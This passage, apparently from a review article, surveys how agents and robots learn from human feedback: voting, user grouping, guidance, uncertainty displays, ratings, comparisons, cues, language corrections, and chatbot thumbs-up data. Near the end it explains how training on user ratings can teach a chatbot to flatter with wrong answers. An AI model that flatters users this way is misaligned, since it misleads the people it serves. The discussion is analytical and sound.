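If one trainer's feedback is too noisy, more trainers can help. In a second version of Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. All 50 models then voted on pairs of stretches, including pairs from other people's sessions. Each pair's label was near 0.5 if the vote was split and near 0 or 1 if it was nearly unanimous. They trained a final reward model on these labels and used it to guide the agents.

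Voting gave the best results in all three games, both for the top 15 trainers and for all 50. In the two mazes, it also beat a reward that experts had written by hand for exploring and getting closer to the target. Zhang and colleagues had treated that expert reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve, but it evidently wasn't the best possible reward for these games.

Voting works well because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of 50 models picks the better stretch 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Mistakes that most people share don't cancel out. Agents did worse when the researchers recorded only which side won and not how close the vote was. Pooling everyone's data to train a single model worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes. Ji and Chen think this was because conflicting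 ratings of similar behaviour interfered with the model's training.

But voting uses more minutes of feedback rather than learning more from the same minutes. It takes the time of 50 people, more than eight hours in total for each maze game. A company with thousands of customers might easily collect that much from a few minutes of each customer's time, but someone teaching her own robot at home can't. For her, the fair comparison is between GUIDE and the individual version of Pref-GUIDE, where the advantage depends on how good a trainer she is.

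### Combining people who want different things

Voting suits a maze because everyone wants the agent to find the treasure. But people may want different things from a household robot, such as speed or quiet, and a vote would serve only the majority. Estimating each trainer's reliability could make this worse, because an agent that judged reliability by agreement with other people would treat an owner with unusual tastes as usually wrong. It might even reverse her labels, as Yamagata and colleagues' agent could.

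A few dozen labels per person are a weak basis for training a separate reward model for each user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method that instead sorts users into a few groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. Having only a few policies also makes it easier for a manufacturer to test them all, which matters for products that need regulatory approval, such as powered exoskeletons.

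PREC begins without looking at anyone's labels. A neural network studies recorded movements from all users and learns to predict how each action will change the robot's position and motion. This gives every group a common description of behaviour, which wrong labels can't distort. The method then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains her "good" and "bad" labels.
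2. It retrains each group's reward model on the labels of its members. Users outside the group also count, but with a small weight, so that a group with only two or three members doesn't learn their mistakes too closely.

Suppose 30 users give 50 labels each and fall into three equal groups. A reward model for each group then learns from 500 labels instead of the 50 from a single user, and one user's wrong labels affect it less.

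Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users. Each user wanted a different mixture of three qualities, such as stability, a steady direction and the right speed, and gave 50 or 100 labels. The researchers scored how well the groups matched the users' real wishes on a scale from −1 to 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though the alternative received the true measurements of the three qualities and PREC did not.

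With three or five groups, PREC's policies also generally suited users better than one policy for everybody or 30 separate ones, both for the average user and for the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error. Together, the common description of behaviour and the small weight for outsiders raised the average score of the least satisfied users from 0.19 to 0.48 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for one robot, but only from 0.13 to 0.17 for another.

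The simulated users made this easier than it might be in practice. Each user judged every stretch of movement by one fixed standard, and three numbers fully described their preferences. Real owners may not fall into a few distinct groups, and if their standards shift as the robot improves, two people with the same tastes could be put in different groups because they gave their labels at different times.

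## Can the agent's behaviour and the interface draw out better feedback?

A trainer's feedback depends on what she sees the agent do and on the buttons available to her, so changing either can improve the feedback before an algorithm interprets it. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied this in the mid-2000s with a computer game in which players taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake.

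### Rewards for the next action

Sophie learned with Q-learning, and the player supplied the rewards. The player dragged the mouse up to give a positive reward, shown as a green box, or down to give a negative one, shown as a red box. In the original version, the player could also attach a reward to a particular object, such as a bowl.

Q-learning applies each reward to the action the robot has just taken, but Thomaz and Breazeal found that players also used rewards to steer what the robot did next. Suppose the robot, Sophie, has just put down a spoon and the player rewards the bowl to get her to pick it up. The algorithm credits that reward to putting down the spoon. The delay windows in TAMER and Deep TAMER wouldn't fix this, because they assign feedback only to earlier actions.

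MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, also reports that players changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the robot. They gave some rewards only as encouragement. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for encouragement, players used the reward channel for it less, and the robot learned better.

The researchers also let players guide the robot. A player could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". Before each action, the robot waited 1.5 seconds for a click. If it got one, it chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose among the actions with the highest values, as before. It then acted, collected any reward and updated its values as usual. A click therefore narrowed the robot's choice without directly changing its action values, much like the action biasing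 that Knox and Stone tested later.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the comparison covered only 28 players, and Thomaz and Breazeal seem to have recruited the guidance group separately instead of splitting the players at random. The pauses also add time, about nine minutes for 368 pauses of 1.5 seconds each. If the robot didn't pause without guidance, guidance saved time only if an action took more than about 1.2 seconds, excluding the pause.

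Guidance may have helped because the clicks gave the robot extra information, or because players no longer had to misuse rewards to steer it. Thomaz tested the effect of the extra information alone by training 20 robots herself on a shortened recipe. She rewarded or punished every action, and guided half of the robots at every opportunity. Guidance cut the number of actions by 39%, from 152 to 93, compared with 55% for the ordinary players. Some of the difference may be because the players stopped misusing rewards, though the two recipes weren't the same.

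Guidance should help most when the robot is uncertain, but a player can't easily tell when that is. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, describes a version in which Sophie looked at objects before acting, and looked longer when it was uncertain. The longer look also gave the player more time to respond.

### A dog that slows down when it is unsure

Peng and colleagues used the pace of their virtual dog in a similar way. The dog learns with SABL, so it has a probability for each task the trainer might have in mind. It sets the speed of its next step in three stages:

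1. For each possible move, it adds up the probabilities of the tasks for which that move is best. The total, p, is the probability that the move is right.
2. It calculates the entropy of the choice, H = −Σ p ln p. This is 0 when one move is certainly right and about 1.39 when all four are equally likely.
3. It converts the entropy into a time for the step, in seconds, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

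T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

| Probabilities of the moves | Entropy H | Seconds for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| 25% each for four moves | 1.39 | 2.00 |

The dog's speed depends on how uncertain it is about its next move, not about the task. In a long corridor, where every task on the list begins with leaving by the same door, the dog runs even if all the tasks are still equally likely. This makes sense, because feedback on such a step can't help it tell the tasks apart. The dog also learns very little from a press when it is already 99% sure of its move, so slowing down then isn't worth the time.

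Peng and colleagues chose the speeds and the curve in preliminary studies. When 60 people trained dogs at constant speeds between 0.5 and 2 seconds a step, the slower dogs took more time to train but needed fewer steps and got more feedback. Another 45 people tried three ways of turning entropy into speed. More of them succeeded with the sigmoid than with a straight line. Training took the most time with a simple threshold, which slowed the dog to two seconds a step whenever H was above 0.1. Under that rule, a dog choosing between two moves has to give one of them a probability of about 98% before it speeds up.

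In the main study, each of the 60 workers trained one dog that moved at a constant speed, either fast (0.5 seconds a step) or slow (2 seconds), and one whose speed varied. The researchers compared the dogs on four measures:

| Measure | Variable-speed dog compared with the fast dog | Compared with the slow dog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks taught successfully | No significant difference | No significant difference |
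| Time until the dog first found a good policy | No significant difference | Significantly less |
| Steps until then | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Number of rewards and punishments | No significant difference | The paper gives no separate test |

The study shows that variable speed avoided the main drawback of each constant speed, which was extra steps for the fast dog and extra time for the slow one. Avoiding extra steps could matter a lot for a physical robot, where every wrong step wears out parts or risks damage. The paper also concludes that the variable-speed dog "dominates" the others on these measures, which would usually mean that it was at least as good on every measure and better on some. The results don't establish that. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two dogs were equally good, especially with only about 30 people per version, and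 the fast dog had the shortest average time in two of the three exercises.

Slowing down also shifted feedback towards the uncertain steps. People responded to a significantly larger share of the slow steps than of the fast ones, and one said they felt "less stressful when the dog slows down". This may be because a slow step leaves up to four times as long to press a button, rather than because people saw the slow pace as a sign of uncertainty. Peng and colleagues told some trainers that the speed depended on the dog's confidence. These trainers gave significantly more feedback, but on the remaining three measures their dogs did about as well as those whose trainers weren't told.

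Most trainers preferred the dog to move at a constant speed (73% of the 86.7% who expressed a preference), which they found easier to predict or control. Many of those who preferred the variable-speed dog called it responsive and compared it to a real dog. It was more popular among trainers who had understood why its speed changed (40%, compared with 22% of those who hadn't), but the difference wasn't significant.

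Predictability also mattered in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), by Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues. In two experiments, with 24 and then 30 participants, machine-learning novices used arrow keys to advise agents in a Minecraft maze. One agent followed advice only 60% of the time. In the first experiment, people gave less advice in the second half of the session to every agent except this one. But they also found it by far the most frustrating, and it needed more steps to get through the maze. As with Knox and colleagues' Tetris agents that made deliberate errors, drawing out more input didn't make the agent better. Another agent paused for two seconds before following advice. In a maze without hazards, it did about as well as an agent that obeyed at once, but it took much longer to train when the maze contained water. All this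 advice told the agents what to do, so people might react differently if they could only judge the agents' actions.

### Showing the trainer a graph

A slow step is only a hint that the agent is uncertain. Li, Hung and colleagues tested showing the uncertainty directly in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013). They recruited people online to train a TAMER agent to play Tetris, and participants could train it as often as they liked over seven days. The analysis covered 51 people: 16 saw only the ordinary game, 19 saw the game with a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, and 16 saw the game with a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

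| | Ordinary game | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback (ordinary game = 1) | 1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Time spent training (ordinary game = 1) | 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Both graphs significantly increased the amount of feedback, but apparently in different ways. Dividing average feedback by average training time gives a rough rate per minute. People with the uncertainty graph gave about twice as much feedback per minute as people with the ordinary game. People with the performance graph gave slightly less per minute but trained for longer.

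The agents that got the most feedback played worst. But neither the performance-graph group's final score nor the uncertainty-graph group's differed significantly from the ordinary group's (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), although the paper's introduction describes the first graph as improving the agents and the second as making them worse. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the quantity of feedback than about what the agents learned.

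Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a management saying, "you get what you measure". People who could see the number of lines tried to increase it, and people who could see the uncertainty tried to reduce it. The way the researchers calculated uncertainty made that easy. They took the distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ from the current board to the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, and combined them:

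U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

As soon as the trainer presses a key, the current board counts as one with feedback, at a distance of zero. The bar then drops by at least 55% whether she pressed the right key or the wrong one, so she is rewarded on the graph for giving any feedback, accurate or not.

People with the uncertainty graph also spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle. Li and colleagues suspect that feedback on such boards was useless or even harmful. This is plausible, since feedback on terrible placements may also have hurt Knox and colleagues' Tetris agents. Among the trainers with the uncertainty graph, those who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

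The variable-speed dog could in principle have the same problem, because a mistaken press can also make it more certain. But its trainer would then see it move quickly in the wrong direction, whereas a shrinking bar looks like progress whether or not the press was correct.

### Prompting people, or letting them choose the moment

A slow step or a graph still leaves the trainer to decide when to respond, but an agent can also ask her for feedback directly. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, people who were prompted gave an average of 9.2 ratings, compared with 5.2 for those who chose when to give them. The unprompted ratings were more mixed, though, so they could carry slightly more information.

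That comparison shows how much the ratings could convey, but not whether they conveyed anything about safety. The researchers therefore compared the ratings with a questionnaire about how safe people had felt, and with how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each rating. Self-started ratings probably reflected people's sense of safety better, though the advantage could be small (estimate 1.0, 95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). The evidence that they better reflected near-collisions with the person was weaker (0.16, interval −0.01 to 0.35), and there was no sign of a difference for near-collisions with other robots.

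A robot would need the evidence on near-collisions more than the questionnaire results, because it has to learn which of its movements brought it too close. The questionnaire gave only one overall score per person, after the session. People who felt less safe may have pressed thumbs-down more often, but not necessarily at the right moments.

The prompts seem to have added little burden, since the researchers found no credible difference between the groups in mental workload or time per rating. Also, if people choose when to give ratings, some may never give any. If the four people who gave no ratings were all in the self-started group, its true average was about 4.5 ratings, not 5.2.

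No robot learned from these ratings, so it is unclear which group would have taught one faster. The prompts also followed a fixed schedule, regardless of what the robot had just done. A robot that asked for feedback after passing close to someone might get feedback that is both frequent and informative, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Telling the trainer what the robot doesn't know

When a robot asks for help, it can also tell the person what it needs to learn. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a way to do this using demonstrations. Suppose a person guides a robot arm several times as it carries a mug across a table. She keeps the mug upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. Either she doesn't care about the laptop or she wasn't paying attention to it. The method looks for features that vary like this, uses a language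 model to discard irrelevant ones, and asks for more demonstrations with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers made sure the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how much a correct explanation helps, not whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

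On average, the explained demonstrations improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the others made it slightly worse (by 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 after watching the robot). The improvement depended on the robot giving extra weight to the feature it had named. Without this weighting, even the explained demonstrations made the result worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

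The explanations did change what people attended to. Nearly everyone reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the other features then varied more between demonstrations, which suggests that people took less care over what the robot hadn't mentioned. Li and colleagues' trainers may have done something similar when a graph drew their attention to uncertainty. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload either. Only five of the twelve people liked the explanations best, while five preferred to watch the robot first and two preferred no guidance.

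Merker and colleagues didn't test evaluative feedback. An explanation might help with that too, because a trainer could be punishing the robot either for getting too close to the laptop or for tilting the mug. If the robot had just asked about the laptop, it could treat the next button press as mostly about the laptop. But the trainer might still punish it for spilling the coffee, and the robot would then draw the wrong conclusion.

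Trainers also form expectations about when a robot is learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely learning follows teaching. It runs from a robot that doesn't learn from the session at all, to one that updates once afterward, to one that updates at intervals during the session, to one that updates continuously. They applied the scale to 20 earlier studies, comparing when each robot learned and when its teacher could see a change.

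In some of these studies the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to adjust their timing and exaggerate their movements for it. In studies where the robot learned only after the session, teachers couldn't see what it had yet to learn and tended to repeat similar demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues, who ran no new experiment, conclude that the timing of human input matters more than the amount. Their evidence is limited because the robots differed in many other ways and most of the studies used demonstrations.

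However, the illusion of learning does occur with rewards and punishments, as it did for the people who trained Ho and colleagues' scripted dog. Trainers can also make the opposite mistake. If an agent learns from a punishment but its new estimate still favours the same action, it will repeat the action, and the trainer may think the agent has ignored her. Deep COACH reduces this risk by pushing the probabilities of the agent's actions closer to equal.

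## Do other signals teach faster than good and bad?

A trainer who presses the red button tells the agent only that a move was wrong. She could instead say how bad the move was, pick the better of two attempts, point in the right direction or explain what matters to her. Each of these can carry more information than a press, but may also take longer, need more skill or go wrong more often. No study seems to have tried all of them with the same people on the same task. The evidence comes from experiments that compare two or three at a time, many with simulated trainers.

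### A thumb or a score out of ten

The smallest change is to replace the two buttons with a scale. Yu and colleagues, whose workers rated the same robot clips twice, gave 45 people "good" and "bad" buttons and another 45 a scale from 0 to 10. Both groups took just under half an hour to rate 200 clips, so the scale added almost no time.

The scale produced less stable answers than the buttons. Ratings changed significantly between the two showings for 27 of the 45 people with the scale and 15 of the 45 with the buttons. But people repeated their score to within two points about as often as they repeated a "good" or "bad", even though random answers would match less often on the scale (about 40% of the time) than with the buttons (50%).

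Yu and colleagues compared raw scores and "good" or "bad" labels with the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH each try to estimate, and found no significant difference in how well they matched. They then wrote a filter, STEADY, which assumes that each person's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for moves the person thought good and one for moves they thought bad. For a generous person whose "bad" scores cluster around 5, a 6 may still mean "bad". The filter recovers the label from the score and adds a measure of confidence. On a robot reaching task, agents that learned from filtered scores did better than agents that learned from raw scores or from "good" and "bad". The extra detail in scores seems to help despite the extra noise, but only if the algorithm allows for how each person uses the scale.

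White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made that allowance in a different way. Their raters put whole stretches of behaviour into n categories, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A reward model predicts a total for each stretch, scaled to a number R from 0 to 1, and the method draws boundaries B between the categories so that each contains as many stretches as the person put there. If someone calls 20% of stretches "bad", the lowest 20% of predictions count as "bad". The predicted probability of category i is then proportional to

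e^(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where k reflects how consistent the rater is. With boundaries at 0.2 and 0.7 and k = 10, a stretch with R = 0.45 has a 76% chance of a "neutral" rating. One with R = 0.7, on the border, is equally likely to be "neutral" or "good".

In simulation, five or six rating categories worked well for a two-legged walker, but two or three were better for a four-legged robot, and adding more made its results worse. White and colleagues suspect this happened because of how they set the simulated rater's category boundaries, so the best number for human raters is still unclear.

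Real raters are noisier than simulated ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people often put stretches of behavior with similar results into different categories, but agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

An interface can also help people score clips consistently. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes one that shows the trainer four clips she has already scored, two with predicted results close to the new clip's and two with similar movements. She can revise the old scores, or skip a clip she finds hard to judge. In a small test with real users, a simulated robot arm learned to press a button from about 300 scores.

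### Which of the two is better?

A trainer who chooses the better of two clips doesn't have to remember a rating scale. Christiano and colleagues made this method practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents using a reward model that learned to predict people's choices.

Teaching by comparison can take hundreds or thousands of choices. According to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, and a robot needed more than 700 to learn to walk forward. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) report in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that Atari games required over 5,500 comparisons per policy. At the backflip's pace of about four seconds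 per comparison, that would take about six hours.

The groupwise tool can record several preferences from a single choice. It sorts up to 200 clips into groups of similar behaviour and shows them on a circular chart, where the user picks two groups and says which is better. If one group has eight clips and the other five, the program draws eight pairs from them and records a preference for each. The tool's designers used it to teach the same robot a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

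Eight preferences from one choice are not equivalent to eight separate judgements, though. In simulations with the number of preferences held fixed, groups selected by an algorithm taught the agent significantly worse than ordinary pairs. Groups selected by a simulated user did much better than the algorithm's groups, and slightly but not significantly better than pairs. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the user look through the clips. Early in training, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over, and obvious comparisons teach it that standing is better than lying down, so it learns to stand still. A user who can see all the clips can find one where it crawls forward and reward that.

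The ten people who tested the tool all used reinforcement learning in their work. Their preferences were wrong 10.8% of the time with groups and 12.8% with pairs. Their agents also scored higher with groups (an average of 1,043, against 648 with pairs), but the difference wasn't significant with so few people. Several found the chart harder to use, so the results may not carry over to untrained people.

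A simpler addition is a slider, which lets the person show how much better one clip is than the other. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), ten slider answers taught a reward model more than ten plain choices did. However, the test favoured the slider because it measured how well each model predicted the person's answers to ten more slider questions.

Comparisons avoid the problem of drifting standards that affects ratings, which is why Ji and Chen converted ratings into comparisons. But a person who compares two terrible clips can't say that both are terrible. White and colleagues tested both signals on the same tasks and report that ratings could teach better, with both simulated and real feedback. People also found rating less demanding and less frustrating. This is some of the most direct evidence available, and it gives little reason to think that an untrained person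 would teach faster with comparisons.

### Pointing the way, or taking over

A trainer who can see which way a move was wrong can tell the agent much more than "bad". Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, used cues such as "more to the left". Their method has three steps:

1. The agent tries random actions, and the trainer says which way each should have gone, or that it was already right.
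2. A neural network learns to predict these cues for any situation and action.
3. During training, the agent proposes an action, the network nudges it in the predicted direction, and this repeats until the action stops changing. The agent does this in every second episode and explores by itself in the others.

The researchers compared cues with both good-or-bad labels and demonstrations on two tasks, using programs as trainers. In a simplified game of billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot. With 500 to 1,000 cues, it needed about a third fewer practice shots. It took five times as many good-or-bad labels to give the same benefit. In the other task, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. It learned to do this from 350 to 500 cues, or from almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels.

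The billiards result is about what the bit calculation would predict. A shot counted as good if it was within 5° of the right direction, which happens with one random shot in 36. Random shots are therefore nearly always labelled "bad", so each label carries only 0.18 bits, while "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" carries about one. For the walking robot the margin was 20°, so the same calculation predicts only a twofold saving. Cues must have also helped the robot in some other way, perhaps because the network could generalise from them more easily.

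In billiards, demonstrations were no better than cues, but 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough for the walking task. Heading roughly towards the goal works well in that task, and a learner can pick that up from a few examples.

Schiavi and colleagues also gave real cues themselves, choosing among "already optimal", "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". They collected 500 cues in under 40 minutes, which was enough to train a policy in simulation. The policy then steered a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. At the same pace, ten times as many good-or-bad labels would take more than six hours. This comparison is fair only if people make no more mistakes with directions than with good-or-bad labels, which nobody measured.

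Cues work best for small corrections. When the researchers turned a trained robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 cues raised it to 82%. In a building very different from the one it had trained in, cues didn't help and sometimes made the robot perform worse.

The trainer can also take the controls when something goes wrong and hand them back afterwards. This shows the agent exactly what to do, but people often step in late, perhaps because they are distracted or waiting to see whether the agent will recover. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but not to stay on the path.

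In a test with a simulated humanoid, a program acted as the expert. After learning from equally large sets of interventions, the agent averaged 4,165 points when the expert stepped in early and 3,343 when it stepped in late, about 20% less.

Their remedy is to ask the expert how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "too late to prevent a crash". The agent uses the answers to learn which earlier moves probably led to trouble. When human experts supervised a simulated car on a motorway, 34% of runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for an agent that only copied the expert's driving and 83% for one that learned from the same driving data plus 2,200 comparisons. But at a busy junction, the method barely reduced crashes and didn't help the car complete more turns.

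### Reading the trainer's face

People frown at robot vacuum cleaners without meaning to teach them anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to make a machine learn from such reactions. They filmed the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody told them that a machine would learn from their faces.

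Faces were hard to read, even for people. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the taxi's objects disguised and tried to work out which kind of object was worth most. Only one did significantly better than chance. A neural network trained on facial movements, nods and head shakes also beat chance when tested on recordings of the same viewers that were left out of its training.

The researchers then let a taxi learn live from ten new people, in one session each. In nine sessions it earned more than a taxi that moved at random. Random movement is easy to beat, and the taxi had a big advantage because it could already plan a route for any set of values. It only had to choose among the six ways of matching three values to three kinds of object.

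With slight changes, the same network could also rate a robot's attempts at sorting rubbish. The researchers averaged its readings of 14 people's faces to rank eight attempts. The ranking agreed fairly well with the true one (a correlation of 0.70, where 0 is chance).

Giving feedback through facial expressions takes no effort, but it does take attention. The viewers in this study had nothing to do except watch, whereas someone at home may be frowning about a phone call. Cui and colleagues expect facial expressions to convey less information than button presses in the same time, but they didn't compare the two. They also warn that companies could use the technique to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent.

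### Saying what matters

Turing wanted to give his child machine orders in a language, and language models now let people do this in ordinary words. In language model predictive control (2024), a language model writes a robot's program and the user corrects it. Training the model on earlier teaching conversations helps it succeed with fewer corrections.

More recent systems use words to explain other signals. If a driver steers a self-driving car away from a traffic cone, the car may also move closer to a puddle and off the centre of its lane. A learner that sees only the steering can't tell which of these the driver wanted. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let the driver say "Stay away from the cones!" at the same time. A language model identifies which features of the situation the sentence is about, suggests how much the weight on each should change (μ), and estimates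 its own uncertainty (σ²). The car then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + (σ²Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here Δ is how much the steering changed that feature, and Λ is how strongly the car keeps the old weight. Λ is much lower for features the driver mentioned. If Λ = 1, then after a clear sentence (σ² = 0.1), the suggestion from the words counts for 0.91 and the steering for 0.09. After a vague "Stay away!" (σ² = 10), the words count for 0.09 and the steering for 0.91.

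The researchers tested this with 12 expert users of a robot arm, then 15 non-experts using a driving simulator. Words alone did about as well as words and corrections together for the experts, but for the non-experts the combination led to significantly smaller errors than either alone. The non-experts tended to say things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature the car was tracking, so the car could interpret the words only with the help of the steering. They also found the combination easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

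Sometimes the robot isn't tracking the right features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses typed corrections to change those features. If the user of a coffee-carrying robot types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronic devices, and remove irrelevant features, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

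Pretrained knowledge saves the trainer the most work in the second change. Someone with only two buttons would have to punish the robot near the laptop, then near the phone, and so on. If there are 20 objects on a table, there are 2²⁰ possible sets to avoid, so choosing one takes 20 bits. If the language model can narrow these down to 30 sensible groups, such as electronics or fragile things, choosing one takes about five bits. The trainer gives one example, and the model uses its pretrained knowledge to identify similar objects.

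Twelve people, five of them new to robots, each gave FLEX and two simpler systems five corrections in a row. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they meant. When the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations, FLEX had learned the intended preferences by the end of the sequence, while the other systems got worse as they collected irrelevant features. But the researchers had chosen those preferences in advance, and most people share them. FLEX's designers acknowledge that it fails when preferences are personal or surprising. For example, an owner who cares about her laptop but not her old phone would have to correct the model's guess about her preferences.

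Neither experiment included a group that taught with good and bad buttons, so neither shows how much time words save. Speech also takes time to process. In QuickLAP, recording and interpreting one remark took roughly three to six seconds.

### When good or bad is enough

Most of these signals take a few seconds each, so what separates them is mainly how much they carry and what they ask of the trainer. The times below come from different people and tasks and include watching the clips, so small differences mean little:

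| Signal | Seconds each | Known errors | What the trainer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, for one clip | 9 | 24% of answers changed on a second viewing | Recognise good behaviour |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 9 | 22% changed by more than two points | Also keep to a scale |
| Choice between two clips | 4 | 13% wrong, among experts | Recognise the better clip |
| Choice between groups | 2 per preference | 11% wrong, among experts | Read a complicated chart |
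| Direction | 5 | Not measured | Know which way to change the action |

Good and bad signals are still the better choice when the trainer can't do the task herself. Zhu and colleagues had to use a program as the expert for their humanoid because it was too difficult for people to control, but anyone can see it fall and mark that as bad.

A teacher can fully correct a robot that only chooses a heading by saying "clockwise", but an arm with seven joints can be wrong in many directions at once, and she may not be able to say what is wrong. She could instead say which of two clips of the arm is better, if she has time to watch both.

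Buttons also suit people who are busy with something else, like the workers in Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop. However, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites evidence that people don't much like teaching this way.

A trainer can combine signals. FLEX uses words to learn that the laptop matters, but it ignores how far away the robot should stay, even if the user types "Stay *even further* away". The trainer could teach the distance by giving a thumbs-down each time the robot passes too close, without having to specify a number.

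## What happens when a product learns from its users' ratings?

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and companies can use the ratings to train the next version. The buttons look like the green and red ones for the virtual dog, but the people who press them want a recipe or some advice and aren't trying to teach anything. Most answers get no rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues report that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages.

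A signal this rare carries at most 0.011 bits per message, compared with 0.28 bits for a press from a trainer who is wrong one time in five. But a million messages can supply up to 11,400 bits, which is 57 times what the lookup table for a 100-square grid requires. Meta gave each version of its chatbot at least a million prompts in a single test.

Volume makes up for a shortage of signals, but it doesn't correct biases that many users share. Suppose a blunt, correct answer gets a thumbs-up from 50% of the people who rate it, and a flattering, wrong one gets 55%. With 100 ratings of each, the five-point gap is smaller than the typical random error of about seven points. With a million of each, the gap is unmistakable, and a model trained on the ratings learns to flatter.

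The people who rate are also an unusual sample. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to say goodbye. Because everyone uses the same model, these habits also affect the answers other people get.

### From a thumb to a changed model

One way to train on ratings is to learn a reward model, as TAMER does. Han and colleagues took a million examples from Meta's chatbot and labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a 0 could mean that the user disliked the answer or didn't react. They oversampled answers with hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples. They then trained a small language model to predict from the conversation whether an answer would get a heart. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one this model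 scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot.

Another way is to train the chatbot on the ratings directly. Many methods for this need comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, but users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

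Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The method first measures how much more likely the answer has become:

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Each rated answer then has a loss, and training minimizes the average:

loss = λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the answer was rated good

loss = λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it was rated bad

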